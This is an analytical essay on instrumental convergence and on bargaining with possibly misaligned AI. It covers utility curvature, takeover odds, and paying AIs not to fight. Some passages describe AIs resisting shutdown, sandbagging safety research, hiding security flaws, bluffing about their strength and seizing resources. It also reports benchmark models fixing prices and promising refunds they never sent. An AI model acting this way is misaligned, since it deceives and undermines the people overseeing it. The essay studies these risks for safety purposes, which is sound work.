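Suppose someone offers a CARA agent with α = 0.01 unlimited resources, at some risk of losing everything it has. If it holds 100 units, it will accept a risk of up to 37 percent. If it holds 1,000, it will accept at most 1 in 22,000, and if it holds 2,000, at most 1 in 485 million. For the same offer, a linear agent would accept any risk short of certainty, however much it held.

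Risk aversion doesn't stop an agent from accumulating resources safely. Suppose three agents each hold 1,000 units and can get 100 more by giving up 99 units, accepting a 1 percent chance of losing everything, or breaking a promise. Keeping the promise adds 20 to v(x) for the agents in the first two rows of the table and 0.01 for the agent in the last row.

| Utility function | Pays 99 units | Accepts a 1 percent chance of losing everything | Breaks the promise |
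|---|---|---|---|
| v(x) + m | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 − exp(−0.01(v(x) + m)) | yes | no | yes |
| v(x) + 1 − exp(−0.01m) | yes | no | no |

Every non-satiated agent gives up 99 units to get 100. The CARA agent in the middle row refuses the gamble, but it still breaks the promise because it ranks sure outcomes exactly as the linear agent does. Only the agent in the last row keeps the promise, because its utility from resources has a ceiling and it values the promise separately. It would break the promise for 100 units if it held fewer than about 415, but if it held more than about 460, no amount would make it do so.

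Training an AI system to be risk-averse could therefore prevent reckless bids for resources but still allow low-risk ones. To limit what a system will do for a sure gain, developers would also need the value it places on resources to level off relative to the other things it cares about.

### Why most goals call for resources

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates it with a robot that only wants to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he argues, the robot will resist being turned off, since it can't play chess when it's off. It will also copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess gives the robot no reason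 to care who gets hurt when it takes them.

Omohundro also argues that capable systems will come to behave like expected-utility maximisers. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so will keep paying to travel in a circle. Anyone who notices can exploit this. Economic competition removes only the inconsistencies that rivals are currently exploiting, but a system that can modify itself has a reason to look for all its inconsistencies.

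The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) is more cautious in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it expects to meet no clever bookmakers or refuses all bets, and that consistency takes effort. So we can't assume that an advanced system will have a utility function at all, let alone a linear one.

Bostrom calls a goal convergent if achieving it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He argues that acquiring resources qualifies because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers, backup systems and defences. An agent could also acquire distant resources with very little effort, since it would only have to build and launch one working self-replicating space probe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources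 from the rest of the cosmos to protect that planet and to calculate how best to arrange it.

Bostrom concludes that acquisition might continue indefinitely "even if it were subject to steeply declining returns". His most extreme example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that it had counted correctly, and then to check again. If checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never stops checking.

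This example depends heavily on the assumption that checking doesn't lower the agent's utility at all. Suppose the agent starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having made a mistake, each check finds and fixes half of the remaining mistakes, and success has a utility of 1. The first check adds 0.0005 to expected utility, and each later check adds half as much as the one before. If each check also lowers utility by one millionth, the agent stops after nine. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would not stop because of a loss that small, since the next paperclip is always worth at least that much to it.

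Bostrom acknowledges some exceptions. An agent without easy ways to gather resources, or to turn them into something useful, may not find it worthwhile to try to get more. An agent that arrives late may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach.

### A model of when an agent leaves a region alone

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, 2016) turns this argument into a mathematical model of a universe divided into finitely many regions, each in some state. At each step, the agent divides its resources into packages, assigns at most one to each region, and keeps the rest. The package determines what the agent can do in that region. The agent's action changes the region's state and may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent chooses the plan that maximizes the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

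Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a single region a "cheap lunch" if it never uses up the resources assigned to it and at some point produces new ones. Building solar panels is close to a cheap lunch, because the panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them.

Suppose humans live in one of the regions, and the agent doesn't care what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if the region offers a cheap lunch, and the agent can spare the resources to start it, then at least one of the agent's best plans extracts resources from the region. This result is weak, since a plan that leaves the region alone might be just as good. They then prove that if the extracted resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan extracts resources from the region.

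The last theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. Suppose the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth 50 to the agent. If the extracted resources would add more than 50 elsewhere, every best plan still involves extraction. If they would add less, the theorem doesn't say what the agent will do. So if an agent's best plan takes nothing from a region, at least one of these must be true:

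- The region offers no cheap lunch, or the agent can't spare the resources to start one.
- The resources wouldn't help the agent anywhere else.
- The agent cares about the state of the region at least as much as it would gain elsewhere.

These theorems cover only extraction, and an agent that extracts nothing may still rearrange the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently scrambled. The agent can scramble a 0 or 1 to get one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may care about some regions more than others.

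Suppose the human region contains four bits and the other regions contain eight, all set to 0. If the agent leaves the human region alone, it can scramble four of the eight and flip the other four, which gives it four 1s. If it scrambles the human bits as well, it gets six. Now suppose the four human bits are already set to 1, and the agent values each at w and a 1 elsewhere at 1. Scrambling a human bit adds half a 1 elsewhere on average, so the agent spares the human bits if w is above 0.5 and scrambles them if it is below. If the people in the region wanted a pattern of 0s and 1s, they would lose it either way, because an agent that cares about the region would fill it with 1s.

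In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades with people only while trading brings in more than taking resources by force or other means. An agent that isn't much more powerful than humanity might therefore trade.

The model describes an ideal agent that knows the consequences of every action and can find the best plan, but real systems may not be able to find such plans. It also places the agent outside the world, which makes threats to the agent's survival awkward to model. The model can include other powerful agents only if the agent can already predict how they will respond. Because the agent's values add up across regions, the agent can't care about how one region compares with another.

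### What linearity adds

The three theorems apply to any agent that can do better elsewhere with the resources it takes, whether or not it values resources linearly. Linearity matters because it determines how much the agent must care about a region to leave that region's resources in place.

Suppose the human region contains 1,000 units of resources, and the agent can turn each unit into one paperclip elsewhere. If the agent values paperclips linearly, it will leave the region intact only if doing so is worth at least 1,000 paperclips to it. If better technology lets it make ten paperclips from each unit, that threshold rises to 10,000. If instead its value for paperclips levels off at 100, caring about the region slightly more than that is enough, whatever the region contains and however good the technology becomes.

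Linearity also weakens a common reason for optimism, that a powerful AI system wouldn't bother with our energy and matter because there is so much in space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that larger supplies elsewhere don't make a smaller supply worthless. They note that each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds on average roughly 10⁸ joules of energy in living matter. They argue that to show an agent would leave these alone, we would have to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking them.

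This reply is right about linear agents, because how much they value resources here doesn't depend on how much they have elsewhere. It is much weaker for agents with declining returns. An agent with log utility and 10²⁰ units would gain only about 10⁻¹⁷ in utility from another 1,000. If it cared about people even slightly, that concern would outweigh the gain.

Instrumental convergence gives most agents a reason to acquire some resources, but an agent that values resources linearly has a reason to keep acquiring them as long as it gains more than it spends. It stops if it has to spend 1.01 units to get one more, but only because it would spend more than it gains, and better technology can always reduce how much it has to spend.

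### Putting off consumption

An agent that acquires resources also has to decide when to use them. Suppose an agent has 100 units, and whatever it doesn't use grows by 5 percent a year. It can use resources in any of 50 years and cares equally about every year. If the agent is linear, a unit used this year is worth 1, while the same unit saved for a year is worth 1.05, so the agent uses nothing for 49 years and then uses all 1,092 units in the last year. An agent with log utility uses 2 units in the first year and 5 percent more each year after that, for a total of 419. It accepts a smaller total because it dislikes using almost nothing in the early years.

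If there is no last year in which it can use its resources, a linear agent has no best plan. It always does better by waiting longer, but if it waits forever, it never uses anything. The expansion of the universe may set a deadline, since Bostrom expects it to eventually put all remaining resources out of reach.

An impatient linear agent may use its resources now instead of investing them. If it values next year's use at 6 percent less than this year's, a 5 percent return isn't enough to make it wait, so it uses everything immediately. A high enough risk of losing everything has the same effect. With a 5 percent return, a patient linear agent waits only if the chance of losing its resources in any given year is below about 4.8 percent. It therefore has a reason to invest in its own security, and a secure linear agent will save more than an insecure one.

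An agent that discounts the future may keep expanding even after the growth of its resources slows, as it eventually must because nothing travels faster than light. Bostrom points out that the resources spent on later probes also lie far in the future, so the agent discounts them as well as the returns. Suppose a probe uses one unit of resources and returns 1,000 units a century later. An agent that discounts by 1 percent a year values that return at about 370 units when it launches the probe, whether it launches today or in a million years. The probe is worth launching unless the agent discounts by more than about 7 percent a year.

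When the agent uses its resources also depends on how the model counts value. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, only the final state of the universe counts, so the agent loses nothing by waiting until the last step to pursue its goals. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) presents a version in which the agent adds up value over every step. That agent has a reason to improve regions early, because it benefits from them for longer.

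A patient linear agent could therefore spend a long time building up its capacity while consuming almost nothing. It would invest any payments it received, which would make it more powerful. People might easily mistake it for an agent that wanted little.

### Does any of this predict what real systems will do?

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that advanced AI would be dangerous. Even if resources are useful for most goals, most agents may not pursue them, and those that do may not go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

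Thorstad applies this to the model with regions. He thinks it is unsurprising that an agent that cares nothing for humanity would treat us badly, and compares this to how he treats coffee beans. But the claim that an agent would care so little needs an argument. In the world of bits, the designers choose how much the agent cares about each region, so they could make it care a lot about ours. They could also bound its utility, make it risk-averse, or have it avoid actions that people would probably consider catastrophic. Thorstad suspects that the agents in the theorems are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider reasons against doing so.

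Some of these remedies work better than others. An agent that cares a lot about the human region won't strip it but will still fill it with 1s, so the designers would also need to get the agent to value the right things about the region. Risk aversion discourages gambles but, as the table above shows, not necessarily taking resources safely. Bounding utility helps more, if the agent separately values something that taking resources would damage. Thorstad's criticism is therefore stronger against the claim that most agents would acquire without limit than against the claim that a linear agent would.

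He also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose an agent can either shut itself down, which puts it in a single state it can never leave, or enter a room where it can move between several states. Turner and colleagues show that however we assign rewards to the states, more ways of shuffling those rewards make entering the room optimal than make shutting down optimal. They take this as evidence that agents tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that agents would also tend to accumulate resources.

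Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep forever but can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. If we don't believe this, we shouldn't trust the argument about shutdown either, and if we do, we can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. This is a good objection to counting reward functions, but it doesn't help with a resource-linear agent, because its rewards aren't randomly shuffled and it has no reason to enter Dreamland unless there are more resources there.

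Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the case for convergence. Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and measures its power by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. He imagines an expected-utility maximiser whose goals are almost unknown to us, so every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. If one option lets the agent do everything another option does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might expand an agent's options in this way, though he notes that this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

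Real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can predict every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth prefers the first option, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it a five in six chance of one. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a one in two chance of that outcome instead of one in three. We can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent it is.

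The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with randomly selected desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that these agents tend to keep their options open, preserve their current goals and leave less to chance, but that disempowering humans might not keep an agent's options open, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would find such power tempting, unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. If there were many powerful agents and none could hope for near-absolute power, he thinks we may be able to predict relatively little from convergence.

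Linearity settles much of what this argument leaves open. On a utility scale from 0 for having nothing to 1 for having everything within reach, a linear agent that holds 1 percent of all resources is at 0.01. It would accept up to a 99 percent chance of ending up with nothing for a chance of controlling everything. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 and 1,000 units is already at 0.99995, so it expects to do very well without seeking power. Tarsney also notes that one agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. If a group of friends would all go along with whatever pizza toppings any of them suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But matter that one agent uses up isn't available to anyone else, so an agent that values matter linearly can't share power in this way.

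This leaves open whether anyone will build such an agent. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the debate and observe that it matters which goals future systems will actually have. Resources could be useful for most possible goals but not for the ones that developers train into their systems. Developers might also deliberately give a system the goal of acquiring power or money, and then we wouldn't need instrumental convergence to explain why it pursued them.

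### Acquisition by trained systems

In experiments, some AI agents have acquired more than their designers wanted, but that alone doesn't show that they value resources linearly. They might have been following an instruction or repeating something that worked in training.

Bales and colleagues describe an example of the latter. In 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a system to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and it learned to collect shields to protect itself from attacks. In an environment without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although nobody had told it to hoard them and they were no longer useful. The experiment doesn't show whether the system valued a tenth shield as much as the first, so it isn't evidence of a linear preference.

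In another case, designers trained a system to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for scoring points. It steered the boat in circles, collecting points indefinitely, and didn't finish the race. The reward counted each point equally, so we would expect this behaviour from an agent that is linear in points. The case shows how designers can accidentally create an objective with no stopping point. But because the system was doing exactly what its reward encouraged, the case doesn't show that it would seek points, or anything else, outside the game.

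More recent experiments have put language models in charge of money. In Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, though its worst run ended with less than $500. A person who tried the task once finished with about $840. In a later version, reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it averaged about $8,000 over a simulated year. Its tactics included fixing prices with competitors and promising a customer a refund that it didn't send.

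These models were following a linear instruction, under which every dollar counted equally, without limit. A model that followed it perfectly would act like a resource-linear agent until the year ended, whatever its own preferences. The misconduct still matters for safety, because people who deploy AI agents in business may well give them similar instructions.

A more informative test would be to tell a model to earn $5,000 and then stop, and see whether it did. Researchers could also let it choose between earning more and something else it had reason to care about, such as keeping a promise to a customer, and vary how much money it already had. An agent with a linear preference of its own would demand the same amount of money to break the promise, whatever its balance, and would look for ways to keep earning after reaching the target.

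## What it costs to pay a resource-linear AI not to fight

An AI system that values resources linearly has a reason to take them by force only if it would gain more that way than by cooperating, so people could try to make cooperation more rewarding. Carl Shulman's *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks* (2010) discusses when an AI would do better to cooperate than to rebel, and researchers have since estimated how much people might have to offer for its cooperation. Part of their reasoning comes from a theory of why countries go to war.

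### The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting

Wars destroy things that the two sides could have divided. Baliga and Sjostrom quote a 1985 observation by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that both sides would usually do better if the likely loser handed over resources without a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from finding such a deal.

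Imagine that an AI and humanity are in dispute over 100 units of resources, and that both are risk-neutral. If they fight, the AI gets everything with probability p, and people keep everything otherwise. Fighting also costs the AI a and people b, measured as shares of the total. Each side compares a proposed division with what it would get on average from fighting:

- The AI expects p − a from fighting, so it prefers any larger share.
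- People expect 1 − p − b. If the AI gets a share s, they keep 1 − s, so they prefer any deal in which s is below p + b.

Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives the AI between p − a and p + b to a fight. This bargaining range is as wide as the total that fighting would waste, a + b, so it exists whenever fighting wastes anything. With p = 50%, a = 5% and b = 20%, the AI would settle for anything above 45 units, and people would give up to 70. If people can make a single final offer, they need to offer only slightly more than 45. Under Nash's bargaining solution, the sides evenly split the 25 units they save by not fighting, and the AI gets 57.5.

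The argument guarantees that a deal exists, but the AI may require a large share of the resources. If the AI had a 10 percent chance of winning, the range of deals acceptable to both sides would give it 5 to 30 units. At 90 percent, it would require at least 85 units.

People can reduce the payment the AI needs by increasing what it would lose in a fight. In an example from *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a paperclip-making AI that cares nothing for people wants zinc that they own. Stealing the zinc is cheaper than buying it unless people punish theft, and they will do so only if they lose less by punishing it than by letting it stand. When that condition holds, an AI that isn't strong enough to escape the penalty will obey the law, because trade is then the cheapest way to get zinc. In terms of the range, the AI needs no payment once a is larger than p.

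Deterrence is harder when the AI could win everything. A penalty of $1 billion is 10 percent of the stakes in a dispute over a $10 billion company, but a negligible fraction of all the resources on Earth. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models an AI whose output is proportional to its resources. People have leverage over it because it would lose output without their help, and because they could impose losses on it if bargaining failed. If it would lose 30 percent of its output without their help and 10 percent from the losses they impose, it would leave people at most 40 percent of the resources. The first source of leverage disappears once the AI can do everything people do, and the second shrinks towards zero unless the losses people can impose grow as fast as the AI's output. A deal could then be peaceful and still leave people worse off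 than they were before AI.

Fearon's argument also requires both sides to be risk-neutral or risk-averse. Risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, because a risk-averse side will accept less than its average result from fighting. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its resources, and fighting gives it an even chance of 100 units or nothing. If fighting destroyed nothing, the agent would still settle for anything above 25 units.

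If an AI is risk-loving, there may be no deal that both sides prefer to fighting. For example, the paperclip maker that must first spend 50 units on a factory would demand more than 75 units to give up an even chance of 100. People would offer at most 50, plus whatever a fight would cost them. If that cost is below 25, no deal is possible.

People are risk-averse about losing everything, which strengthens a linear AI's bargaining position. If their utility is the square root of what they keep, they would give up as much as 75 of the 100 units to avoid an even chance of losing them all. If fighting has no other costs, the Nash bargaining solution gives the AI about 63.

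Some things can't be divided, such as control of a particular government. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even then. If the AI would win half the time by fighting, a coin toss gives each side the same chance as a fight without the damage, and a linear AI values the toss as much as half the prize. But the loser has to accept the result, so the sides still need a way to make promises binding.

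Keeping the peace may also use up resources. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists the costs of peace as a separate reason why rational sides might fight. In the example with a 25-unit saving, people and the AI would have nothing to gain from a deal if guarding against each other afterward used up 30 units.

### The price for linear and CARA agents

Forethought considers a paperclip maker that is risk-neutral in resources and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from trying, people would have to offer it more than half of all resources. Forethought sees three problems with this offer: most of the universe would go to paperclips, the AI would be in a good position to seize the rest, and it might not believe that people would hand over so much.

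The AI needs an even larger share if it doubts that people will keep their word. If it thinks they will keep it with probability q, and expects nothing if they don't, an offer of a share s is worth qs to it on average. Fighting is worth p on average, so the AI prefers the offer only if s is above p/q. When p is 50 percent and q is 51 percent, it needs about 98 percent of all resources.

A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would accept far less in the same situation. However much it wins, its utility can't go above 1, so a 50 percent chance of taking over is worth at most 0.5. An offer of x dollars that it trusts at 51 percent is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)). The agent accepts if

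0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires exp(−0.01x) to be below 0.01/0.51, or 1/51, so x must be above 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. Forethought rounds this up to $394. In general, the price is ln(q/(q − p))/α, and the table compares it with the linear agent's price.

| Chance of takeover (p) | Chance that people pay (q) | Linear agent's price | CARA agent's price (α = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
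| 50% | 51% | 98.0% of all resources | $393.18 |
| 50% | 90% | 55.6% | $81.09 |
| 10% | 90% | 11.1% | $11.78 |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | $1.12 |

Risk aversion makes deals much cheaper, but it does not help with an AI that is almost certain of winning. Whether an AI is risk-averse or values resources linearly, it will reject any offer if it thinks it is more likely to win than to get paid.

Forethought converts the $394 into a wage of about 10 cents a day, assuming the agent discounts future payments by 10 percent a year. It recommends paying every running copy of the AI, since copies might not care about each other's income. Paying a million copies would cost about $100,000 a day. An agent with α ten thousand times smaller would need about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which Forethought considers affordable for a system that does superintelligent work.

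An agent can also be too risk-averse to cooperate. Forethought compares cooperating for a 51 percent chance of $394 with stealing $10 with a 99 percent chance of getting away with it. With α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. With α = 0.1, the figures are 0.51 and 0.63, so the agent would steal.

### Paying for one task

Developers might want to bargain for something smaller than a promise not to rebel, such as help with safety research. A misaligned AI has a reason to deliberately underperform (sandbag) on any task that would reduce its chance of taking over. In Forethought's example, settling a conjecture that matters for safety would lower this chance from 50 to 49 percent, and a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 percent of the universe in return.

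We can reproduce this figure by assuming that the AI could still rebel after the task and would keep its payment if the rebellion failed. It would then get everything in 49 percent of cases and a share s in the other 51 percent, so doing the task is worth 0.49 + 0.51s. This is more than 0.5 if s is above 0.01/0.51, or 1.96 percent. The same reasoning for a CARA agent gives a price just above $1.98, which matches Forethought's figure of $1.99.

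Paying the AI to lower its chance of taking over one percentage point at a time costs the same in total as paying for a promise not to rebel. Fifty such tasks would bring its chance to zero. The first would cost 1.96 percent of all resources and the last about 0.5 percent, for a total of 50 percent.

Payment can encourage good work only if people can tell good work from bad. Suppose that good safety research would remove the AI's 50 percent chance of taking over, while bad research would preserve it. If nobody could tell the difference, the AI would be paid for bad research too, and a linear AI would do good research only in exchange for all resources. If audits caught bad research nine times out of ten, and the AI got nothing when caught, a linear AI that trusted the developer to pay would do good research for 5.3 percent of all resources. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would do it for $5.41.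 Audits greatly reduce the required payment in both cases, but no developer could pay 5.3 percent of all resources.

### When the payment is itself power

An AI that is given money or compute in return for cooperating could use it to fight for the remaining resources. States face the same problem. According to notes on Fearon's article at Wikisum, a site that summarises political science, most conflicts between states are over resources, which are also the source of military strength. A state that gains resources in a negotiation can't credibly promise to use them only peacefully. Powell's examples of bargaining that affects future bargaining power include the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war.

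A simple model shows how this can raise the price of peace. Suppose that paying the AI a share s raises its chance of winning from p to p + ks, where k measures how useful the payment is in a fight. The AI loses the payment if it fights and loses, and fighting costs it nothing else. It stays peaceful only if s is at least p + ks, so the lowest price is

s = p/(1 − k).

With p = 10%, the required payment is 10 percent when k is 0, 20 percent when k is 0.5, and 100 percent when k is 0.9. When k is 0.5, a payment of 10 percent raises the AI's chance of winning to 15 percent. Matching that with a payment of 15 percent raises the chance to 17.5 percent, and so on, until both converge on 20 percent. If k is above 0.9, no payment is enough.

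People may refuse to pay this much even when a smaller payment would leave both sides better off than fighting. If the AI has a 10 percent chance of winning and fighting would cost people 5 percent, they can expect to keep 85 percent by fighting but only 80 percent by paying the AI 20 percent, so they would rather fight. Both sides would do better if the AI accepted 12 percent and never used it to fight, but the AI has no way to make that promise binding. If fighting would instead cost people 20 percent, they would pay up to 30 percent, and peace would be possible as long as k was no higher than two thirds.

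The payment deters the AI from fighting because the AI would lose it if it fought and lost. If the AI could keep the payment, it would risk nothing by fighting, and a linear AI would fight unless it already had everything.

In reality, k would not be constant. The first data centre an AI controlled might improve its chances much more than the hundredth, so even a small payment could be dangerous.

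With CARA agents, the payments are too small for this to matter much. Forethought compares paying them to a dictator giving his generals expensive wine. The generals already command troops, so the wine doesn't make a coup much easier, but it may make them less interested in one. Forethought also expects CARA agents to be extremely reluctant to make risky investments, so they would build up wealth less easily than a patient linear agent.

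### When the AI is getting stronger anyway

An AI may also become more powerful without being paid, as developers build more capable versions. Fearon and Powell both analyse the commitment problem this kind of shift creates, in which the side getting stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms.

Suppose each side would lose 10 percent of the total resources by fighting, whoever wins, and any deal splits the savings from not fighting evenly. The AI's share of a deal then equals its chance of winning. If that chance is 10 percent today, people can fight now and keep 80 percent on average, or wait and bargain later. If the AI's chance rises to 15 percent, waiting leaves them with 85 percent, so they wait. If it rises to 60 percent, waiting leaves them with 40 percent, so they do better to fight now. In this example, people prefer to fight whenever the AI's chance will rise by more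 than 10 percentage points, the share they would lose by fighting. Powell similarly finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down.

For AI developers, the alternative to a deal may be to halt development. In Mohseni's model, people can stop the transition to a more capable, independent AI, and they do so if the next agreement would leave them worse off than the current one. Halting can leave both sides worse off, and the AI could prevent this by committing in advance to a later division of resources. Mohseni therefore recommends developing ways to bind AI systems while people can still halt the transition, since any later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. The commitment would also have to bind a system that might eventually outthink the people enforcing it.

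### Delays, conditions and restrictions

Developers could reduce the danger by controlling when and how the AI gets its payment. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that the developer donate money on the AI's behalf to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The foundation would keep most of the money invested until society had become stable and people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then spend the money on anything harmless.

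Under this arrangement, the AI can't use most of the payment to fight while people are still vulnerable, and it may lose the payment if it breaks the deal. The arrangement also gives the AI a reason to want people to stay in control.

A patient linear agent loses little from the delay, because it would have invested most of the money anyway. An impatient agent would want a larger payment. Forethought calculates that a five-year delay raises the $394 payment to about $633 for a CARA agent that discounts the future at 10 percent a year.

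*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a legal entity, the A-corp, through which AI agents could hold assets. One worry is that a misaligned AI might use its assets to turn against people sooner. *How to Count AIs* replies that misaligned agents would want resources anyway and would otherwise acquire them less visibly. If they held assets through A-corps, governments could monitor the agents and confiscate their assets.

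A restricted payment is worth less to the AI, however, because the AI can't use it freely for its own goal. If a restriction reduces the value of a payment by a fifth but lowers k from 0.5 to 0.1, the payment needed for an AI with a 10 percent chance of winning falls from 20 percent to 0.1/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 14 percent. If the restriction lowers k by the same amount but halves the value of the payment, the payment needed rises to 25 percent. Forethought recommends making payments as flexible as possible while carefully vetting what the AI asks for.

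### Why early systems may be cheap

Redwood Research's proposal is about early schemers, AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but have at most a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Even a linear AI in this position would accept slightly more than 1 percent of all resources if it were sure of being paid, and 2 percent if it thought people would pay half the time.

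Such an AI has poor alternatives, since its developer will probably replace it with a more capable system. It could hope that its successor shares its goals or will reward it for its help. It could also try to influence the successor's training. Redwood Research thinks these options are generally worse than a deal with people. To influence the training, for example, the AI would have to shape its successor's goals in secret, when its own developers had failed to shape its goals even while working openly.

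A deal with an early AI can also benefit both sides at the expense of a later AI. Suppose that without a deal, people have a 70 percent chance of keeping control, a later AI has a 29 percent chance of taking over, and the early AI has a 1 percent chance. If the early AI revealed what it knew about security flaws and stopped sabotaging safety research, people's chance might rise to 90 percent and the later AI's might fall to 10 percent. In return, people could promise the early AI 5 percent of everything if they kept control. People would then expect 85.5 percent instead of 70, and the early AI would expect 4.5 percent instead of 1. People have an advantage over the later AI because they can negotiate with the early AI first.

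The AI could also do something useful that people can verify immediately, such as demonstrating that it is misaligned. Developers could then be more careful with it and its successors.

These amounts are still very large in absolute terms. One percent of all future resources is more than any company owns, so a developer could not promise it without help from governments, and even governments could not easily bind future generations. Redwood Research points out that many misaligned systems might want less. An AI might care about its own wellbeing, about a near-term cause such as animal welfare, or about paperclips but not value twice as many twice as much.

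One online response to the proposal suggested basing the offer on the AI's values, with large payments for linear AIs and small ones for AIs that would settle for less. But an AI with modest wants would then have a reason to pretend to be linear. Developers might avoid this by offering a choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50 percent chance of 2 percent of all resources. A linear AI would choose the gamble. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would take the $1,000, which gives it a utility of 0.99995, compared with at most 0.5 from the gamble.

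### Whether the AI would believe the offer

Redwood Research considers the central obstacle to deals to be that people struggle to make credible promises to AIs. AI systems have no legal standing to enforce a contract, and their developers control almost everything they see. Forethought adds that users and developers will probably make fake offers, which would give AIs less reason to trust real ones. An AI may also doubt that it will receive a payment due far in the future if it expects society to change radically before then.

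Developers could build trust by paying small sums reliably, setting up legal bodies to handle payments, and reserving certain channels for genuine offers. If they documented these measures in public records, an AI might be able to check that an offer was real. A long record of paying 10 cents a day would be good evidence that a developer would keep paying it, but much weaker evidence that people would hand over a tenth of the universe.

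As Redwood Research notes, implausibly large offers may reduce trust. Suppose the AI's trust falls by one percentage point for every percentage point of the resources it is offered, from complete trust in a tiny offer to none in an offer of everything. A share s is then worth s × (1 − s) to a linear AI, which is never more than 25 percent. An AI with a 10 percent chance of taking over would accept as little as 11.3 percent, but no offer would satisfy an AI with a chance above 25 percent.

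A linear AI is also vulnerable to larger promises from someone else. If it trusts its developer at 90 percent and a criminal group at 10 percent, the group can beat an offer of $1 million by promising slightly more than $9 million. The same group could never outbid the developer for a CARA agent's cooperation, since a 10 percent chance of any amount has a utility of at most 0.1.

### Bluffing

The share of resources a linear AI requires not to fight rises with its chance of winning, so it gains by convincing people that this chance is high. If only the AI knows its chance, the result can be a fight, just as private information can prevent an efficient sale between two traders. Suppose people think the AI's chance is equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent, and fighting would reduce their expected share by 20 percentage points without reducing the AI's. If they offer slightly more than 50 percent,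 the AI always accepts, and they keep about half. If they offer slightly more than 10 percent, a weak AI accepts and they keep about 90 percent, while a strong AI fights and they get 30 percent on average. The low offer gives them about 60 percent on average, so risk-neutral people make it and fight half the time. They would do better with the high offer only if fighting reduced their share by more than 40 points.

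With a CARA agent, the same uncertainty about its chance of winning hardly matters, because people can pay the higher price every time. If the agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that people will pay what they promise, its price for not fighting is $11.78 with a 10 percent chance of winning and $81.09 with a 50 percent chance.

An AI might have to give up some of its strength to prove it. If it revealed a security flaw that it could use to escape, people would fix the flaw, and its chance of winning would fall. Redwood Research adds that an AI has a reason to disclose nothing until it is confident that people won't use the information against it. By default, the AI also forgets the negotiation afterwards, while the people involved remember it.

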